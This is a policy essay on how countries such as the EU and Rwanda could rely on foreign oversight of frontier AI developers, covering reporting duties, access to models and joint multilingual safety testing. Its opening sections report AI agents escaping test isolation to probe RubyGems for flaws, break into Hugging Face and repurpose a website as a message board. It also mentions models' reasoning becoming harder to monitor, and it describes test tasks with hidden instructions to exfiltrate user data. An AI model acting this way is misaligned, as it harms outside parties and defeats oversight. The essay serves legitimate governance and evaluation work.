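The AI Office didn't hear of every incident from the company involved. In September, outside security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report of the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had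 looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

OpenAI may have had a legal basis for staying silent. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The AI Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that takes over a little-used website might cause none of these and still give a regulator good reason to worry about what an agent might do next. Herbosch argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

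The AI Office has opened a confidential channel to learn more from people who work with AI developers. Insiders knew about the hidden silicone at PIP and the changes to Boeing's software long before regulators did. But an engineer in San Francisco would take a risk by using the European channel. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators.

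### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before the requests.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. She didn't name the companies but said some had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact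 with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

Requests about the summer incidents followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported this on 17 October, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The exact date of the requests is uncertain. Virkkunen mentioned requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, but the subjects she listed closely match those of August.

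The Commission's questions suggest what the voluntary documents lacked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. A company that volunteers information can describe its best-known incident thoroughly and leave out the others, and it has little reason to trace every European victim. After a formal request, the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete.

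The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and may notice that it is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI reported that this had become harder and less reliable with Astra, as Martino Lena notes, but released the model anyway and treated its trained tendency to behave well as the main safeguard. A regulator that planned to check models by reading their reasoning would have the same difficulty.

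Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

| Power | What it allows | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by early December 2026 |
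|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demanding documents and written answers | Used; officials are assessing the replies |
| Evaluation | Testing a model, with employee-level access if needed | Not used |
| Corrections | Requesting changes, up to withdrawal from the EU market | Not used |
| Interim measures | Urgent orders before a formal case opens | Not used |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not used; formal cases in preparation |

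The AI Office has not yet run its own tests to check the companies' answers, though it has moved about as fast as California, which sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

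### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

The summer incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. The purpose of the exclusion is easy to defend, since a law on products sold in Europe would otherwise apply to experiments in Californian laboratories.

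According to Faisal, Commission officials instead think the exclusion stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. People familiar with the planned cases also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover anything before release. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to run their tests in isolation, and a court might not accept that a test became a real-world one because the isolation failed.

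Whether Anthropic can call its tests pre-release research could depend on the model. According to Faisal, the company's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model it had never released. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in Europe when Anthropic tested it, the company could hardly make that argument. The argument would be much stronger for the unreleased model.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue that the Commission is not allowed to punish conduct from before it had the power to issue fines. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission might avoid this objection by focusing on how the companies assessed and reported the risks after 2 August 2026.

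On 9 October Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That same day, the Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. If the lawyers who doubt Virkkunen's claim are right, a host country with one of the world's strictest AI laws would still depend on the home country to oversee the stage at which these incidents happened.

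### Who delayed access to Mythos

A host can also have trouble getting access to a model, as with Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations. The US government's export control directive of 12 June then barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That release came at around the time of the directive. While the directive applied, Anthropic could not have given the model to European officials. By September the US government had presumably lifted the directive, narrowed it or made an exception for ENISA.

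These dates don't show how much of the three-month delay was due to Washington, or whether Anthropic would have included ENISA among its first partners without the directive. The EU's options depend on who caused the delay. If Anthropic did, the EU could respond with a formal demand and eventually a fine. But if Washington did, a fine would punish Anthropic for obeying its own government, and the EU would have to negotiate with the United States instead.

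ENISA's access also differs from oversight. As a cybersecurity agency, ENISA can use a model like Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in European systems before attackers exploit them. But it doesn't enforce the AI Act, and it can do this without learning whether Anthropic's safeguards work. To judge those safeguards, the AI Office would need broader access, including to Anthropic's internal records.

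Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers, but Anthropic gave it no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena allows that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that oversight then depends on a company's good faith when it should depend on regulators.

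No statute gave the British institute the power to insist. The EU has a statute, but it may not apply until a model reaches the European market, and a developer can keep a model off that market. European officials would then have no clear right to test the model, even though the model's agents could still attack a European company during an American experiment. Of the three governments, only the American one has shown that it can decide who may use an unreleased or restricted model, but it tests models before release only with the developers' consent.

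### Hungary's proposal to place EU teams inside developers

By early November, Hungary had proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI developers. Such a team could see an incident as it happened instead of waiting for a report, and might have learned of the RubyGems case months before outside researchers published it. The Commission can already demand the same access as an employee, but only for a particular evaluation and on terms set in advance.

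The proposal would strain the AI Office's staff, since four people at each of five developers would take 20 of the 36 people in its evaluation unit. Staff placed with developers would also need protection from the kind of pressure that Boeing's managers put on employees who acted for the American regulator. The EU could move them between developers every year or two, much as it requires credit rating agencies to rotate their analysts.

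Location is a bigger obstacle. The developers' main laboratories are in the United States, where European officials have no power to enter a building without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted private assessors, but on agreed terms that let the companies redact some information. They would probably be more reluctant to admit foreign officials, who could use what they learned to impose a fine.

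The US government, which barred foreigners from using Mythos in June, might also object to European officials reading Anthropic's internal records in December. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU had so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global AI agreement. EU leaders hoped for more from Congress after the Democrats won both chambers, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected this to take time. The EU could start smaller, with developers based in Europe such as the French company Mistral, without needing a foreign government's goodwill. It would gain practice but learn little about the American models that worry it most.

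### What a smaller host could do

Rwanda has none of the AI Office's powers, and a fine based on a developer's Rwandan revenue would be too small to matter. Rwanda can still ask Claude its own medical questions, and it could write other checks into its contracts. For example, it could require Anthropic to send Rwanda the same incident notices it sends the AI Office, at very little extra cost.

Rwanda could also try to use European findings. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that guarantees its protection. The Commission would decide what to share, and Rwanda would need a secure way to store it. If the AI Office told Rwandan officials only that it had tested a model's safeguards and found them weak, they could restrict the model in clinics without seeing the weights or repeating the tests.

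## Under what conditions could a host rely on home-country AI oversight now?

If Rwanda restricted a model because the EU's AI Office had found its safeguards weak, Rwanda would be relying on another host's regulator. The EU could consider relying on American officials, who are closer to the developers. Five conditions can help a host judge either decision. The other country's rules should aim at comparable results, and its officials should supervise developers effectively. The host should have access to the evidence and hear about important changes in time to respond. It should also be able to end the arrangement without hurting its own people more than the developer. The SEC asked for most of these conditions before it let swap dealers follow British rules.

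### The EU and American oversight

The AI Act places four extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The American state laws require similar work. CSIS found that the EU and the states all expect developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Suppose the EU let developers meet these duties by complying with American law.

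If the EU relied on American oversight, many models it now covers would no longer be covered. The thresholds in California and New York cover only three models on Epoch AI's list from May 2026. The EU's lower threshold covers those three and about fifteen more, and no American duty would apply to the additional models. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which no official in California can do.

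European and American rules also define harm differently. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down the computers at a hospital in Lyon for a week, and nobody dies. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have two days to report this if it counted as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California would probably not require a report, because the damage would fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. As CSIS notes, the EU's list of risks also includes threats to fundamental rights, which the state bills leave out. American rules are therefore comparable for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only when the possible harm is enormous.

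American supervision is weaker than the rules. No official regularly inspects a frontier developer, and CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent. Outsiders also have trouble judging work done for national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out national-security rules because governments often don't publish them, and researchers can't tell an unpublished rule from a nonexistent one. European officials would have the same difficulty with the White House's unpublished framework.

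The AI Office could still use its own powers to demand evidence from developers, though the US government might block access, as it blocked foreigners' access to Mythos in June. No agreement requires US officials to warn the EU before they change their rules or stop testing.

The EU would also have to amend the AI Act, which has no procedure for recognising foreign oversight. The amendment could include a right to withdraw recognition, but that right would be of little use if the AI Office had let its own testers go in the meantime.

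As a smaller step that needs no change in the law, the AI Office could use CAISI's results as evidence about biological and cyber capabilities, while still deciding for itself whether the developer had complied. If those results replaced half the work on each model, the AI Office's small evaluation unit could test twice as many models. CAISI would have to share its methods as well as its scores, and the AI Office could stop using the results if it doubted them.

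### A country that relies on the EU or Britain

Rwanda is not one of the ten members of the international network of government AI institutes and would struggle to test a frontier model for biological weapons risks. The EU and Britain could each offer something different.

The EU's rules on systemic risk are broader than any American state's, and its AI Office can demand a developer's records. But by early December the office had not used these powers to evaluate any model, so Rwanda would be relying on what it might do. The office's officials also work for Europeans, and while they can open an evaluation to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, nothing requires them to investigate one that affects only Rwandan clinics.

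On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute could help Rwanda design a test or read a developer's report, but it can't insist on seeing a model or its developer's records. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

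| Condition | EU relying on American oversight | Rwanda relying on the EU | Rwanda relying on Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable rules | Partly: similar procedures, but fewer models and harms | Yes for catastrophic risks; little on Rwandan uses | No binding safety rules for frontier developers |
| Effective supervision | No: testing depends on consent | Strong powers, but no model evaluated yet | Experienced testers who cannot insist on access |
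| Access to evidence | Through the EU's own powers, unless Washington blocks it | Possible under a confidentiality agreement | Offer of expertise; company records only if developers agree |
| Notice of change | No agreement between regulators | None promised; an agreement could add it | None promised |
| Usable power to withdraw | Yes, if American results serve only as evidence | Yes, but Rwanda has no assessment of its own to fall back on | Yes, with the same gap |

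Rwanda should also ask where the European or British evidence came from. If the AI Office and the British institute both based their conclusions on Anthropic's own tests, Rwanda could mistake one source of evidence for two. French and American supervisors relied on each other in much the same way in supervising AIG.

For a country in this position, foreign warnings about a model are more useful than foreign clearances. If the AI Office finds that a model's safeguards are easy to get around in English, that is a problem in Rwanda too, since people there can also write in English. But a finding that the safeguards work well in English and French doesn't show whether they work in Kinyarwanda.

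### Which test results hold across borders

A model version that can help design a pathogen in London can also do so in Kigali, so one good test of dangerous capabilities could serve dozens of countries.

Besides the version and the testers' methods, the host would need to know how long the result stayed valid. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a case must state the conditions under which it holds. The paper's example allows for one year of improvement in prompts and tools and a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case. A host could likewise give each foreign result an expiry date.

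Governments have made the most progress on this kind of evidence. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026), the international network's guide, sets out a common method for tests that a computer can grade, most of which measure capabilities. It does not cover tests of safeguards or AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. So two institutes that follow it may produce comparable scores and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough. In February, the network's members had agreed on principles such as reproducibility but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

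Even a sound capability test can mislead. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. Harm also depends on local conditions. A model that finds old software flaws would do more damage in a country where hospitals rarely update their computers.

| Question about a model | Can a foreign test answer it? | What the host should add |
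|---|---|---|
| Can it help someone make a biological weapon? | Largely, if the version and method are known | Confirmation that the local version is the same |
| Can it break into computer systems? | Largely | A check of how exposed local systems are |
| Does the developer protect the weights from theft? | Yes, if the assessor had inside access | A recent date on the report |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests in Kinyarwanda? | No | Local prompts and reviewers |
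| Does it follow Rwanda's treatment guidelines? | No | Tests by local nurses and doctors |
| Are its answers lawful in Rwanda? | No | Review by local lawyers |

### What the joint tests found in ten languages

The network has tested safeguards in several languages, and its results are the best evidence for keeping some checks local. The testing began with a small trial in late 2024. According to NIST, the American standards agency, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same three tests on one of Meta's Llama models. They knew two of the tests were probably too easy, but ran the trial to learn how to work together.

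*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger exercise in which institutes from nine members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests, another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again.

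On average, the human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than the English results, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of them. Some serious weaknesses do not show up in these averages. On prompts designed to trick the models, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category.

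Both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A host therefore can't estimate the score in its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model advised caution but explained how to preserve the sample. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it. At the Telugu rate, the grader would mislabel roughly as many answers as the better model got wrong on average.

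Local law caused a different problem. One prompt was supposed to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that counted as a failure elsewhere could be lawful there.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they graded a single run in each language and had few reviewers. Both models are also far behind today's best. The scores are weak evidence about Claude, but the problems with translation, grading and local law would affect tests of any model.

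The network then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for outright fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

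One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the other in about 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than in the earlier exercise, but they partly reflect trouble using the tools, which could make an agent fail even a harmless task. One agent did better in English, but the other did not. The AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

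Neither exercise included Kinyarwanda. Rwanda could adapt the public prompts with help from Kenya, which has already adapted them for Kiswahili. If a nurse can grade 20 answers an hour, two nurses could each grade 700 answers in 35 hours. A health ministry could afford this grading, which no foreign regulator is likely to do.

### Models that anyone can download

Downloadable models change the results for most of the five conditions. Access becomes easy because a host doesn't need anyone's permission to test the exact files its hospitals will use. Notice of change matters less because a file on a hospital's computer stays the same until the hospital replaces it.

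Downloadable models are hard to withdraw. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous flaw in Claude, it can change the model on its own servers for everyone at once. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Even if the EU ordered the company to stop distributing the files in Europe, copies would remain on thousands of machines. People with the files can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

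Home oversight of a downloadable model is most useful before release. A host should want the home country to have tested what the model could do without safeguards, because it has to assume someone will remove them. China's and California's rules don't guarantee this, because both exclude some developers of downloadable models.

After release, the host has to supervise the organisations that use the model. This may be easier than supervising a foreign developer. Part of the reason is that businesses that follow the rules don't want competitors to gain by ignoring them, as Hacker and colleagues point out. A health ministry, for example, could require every clinic to register the models it runs. If a model proved faulty and 180 of 200 clinics had registered, the ministry could tell those 180 that same day to stop using it, but would still have to find the other 20.

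Registration would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same files to attack Rwandan banks. To address that risk, countries have to warn one another. The World Internet Conference called for shared arrangements to help governments quickly detect dangers from open models, trace who was responsible and respond in proportion to the severity of the risk.

### The case for deferring to the home country

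Governments that want lighter regulation gained ground in 2026. In September, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call for policies that deliberately promote innovation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying governments should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

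A supporter of broad deference could build on their arguments, although neither was talking about recognition between countries. The home government can question developers at their headquarters and share secret intelligence about threats, while separate reviews by every host would take up the time of the same few experts. A developer might skip the smallest markets. Delay can also harm people. If a model helped Rwandan nurses catch ten missed diagnoses a week, a six-month review would leave about 260 patients undiagnosed.

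This argument is strong where a competent home supervisor exists, as in much of aviation and medicine. The United States doesn't yet have one for frontier AI. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) quoted Huang as saying that every company must take responsibility for developing the technology safely. A host that relied on US oversight would mostly be relying on the developers.

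### Shared evidence, local decisions

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Joel Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, proposes that regulators share evidence without having to reach the same conclusions. Every evaluation report would state which version was tested, how much access the testers had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical methods they used and which dangers they covered. Countries could still use different tests and set different limits.

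A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a European report and decide whether it was good enough. If the report showed that testers had spent two days with the public version of a model, Japan might accept that for a homework assistant but ask for more before letting the model help run a power grid. The developer would prepare one package instead of five, and each government would remain responsible for its own decision, much as WHO recommends for medicines.

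The proposal requires less agreement than mutual recognition, and the network's guide to testing is a step towards it. But putting a weak test in a common format doesn't improve the test. Christoph acknowledges that there are few qualified evaluators, and a host with no specialists might not notice that an important test was missing. Some countries may also prefer to pay for their own system because their experts learn by running tests.

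### Independent review by the host

Supporters of independent review can argue that a second review helps only if it doesn't rely on the first. Suppose a regulator misses a serious flaw in one model out of five. If a second, equally good regulator works independently, both will miss the flaw in only one model out of 25. If the second regulator just reads the first one's report and agrees, the chance of a miss stays at one in five. American border inspectors caught bad beef from Brazil because they didn't depend on Brazilian inspectors.

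A host also knows what matters locally. Officials in California are unlikely to test whether a model understands how a Rwandan mother describes a child's fever. For problems that only the developer can fix, Hacker and colleagues suggest that host countries form coalitions and influence international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each on these standards, so small countries have more influence over them than they have over a developer they threaten with fines.

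The case for independent review is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, because few countries have the specialists or secure facilities to test for them. A country with a small budget would do better to use shared evidence on those capabilities and keep its own reviewers for local languages and services. The EU has more reason to duplicate some American tests, because it has the power to demand access and many smaller countries may rely on its results.

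### Certifying countries instead of companies

A small host would have an easier task if a trusted international body had already assessed the home country's oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' oversight and leave each country to supervise companies. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. The paper also suggests controlling exports of specialised hardware to those countries.

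The idea of certifying countries comes from existing organisations that monitor governments, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), such bodies check whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. Rwanda can't check enforcement alone, but a body like this could. It would need to certify only a handful of countries to cover most frontier developers.

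The penalty is harder to make credible. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to ban a large share of American goods, because so many American companies use AI. Few governments would do that to their own economies. The threat would work better against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an imported chair was designed with an uncertified model, and an import ban wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the model itself.

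In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a simpler penalty, which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced AI chips. Chips are easier to count than goods made with AI's help, but most leading chip designers are American, so the ban would put little pressure on the United States. Belfield also notes that the plan would make much less sense if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power.

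Certification could still be useful without any penalty. An organisation might publish an assessment of how many inspectors each home country has, what they have examined and whether foreign regulators can see the results, much as WHO grades medicines regulators. A certificate based only on statutes would repeat the mistake of the European supervisors who approved American oversight of AIG on the basis of a questionnaire.

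### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham's government has set out four aims for it. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

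If countries turned the aims on reporting and independent checks into law, hosts would have much more to rely on. American developers would have to undergo outside review even if they stayed below the thresholds in the state laws. But the Prime Minister's Office did not mention a right for host countries to see the results or be told about changes in advance. It said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

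A broad G20 agreement on the Compact is possible, since China, Russia and the United States all backed the Carolina Principles in September, but those principles required very little of developers. Britain may have to choose between a weak agreement that everyone signs and a stronger one among fewer countries. The smaller group could still help Rwanda if its members agreed to send incident reports and test summaries to any host that could keep them confidential.
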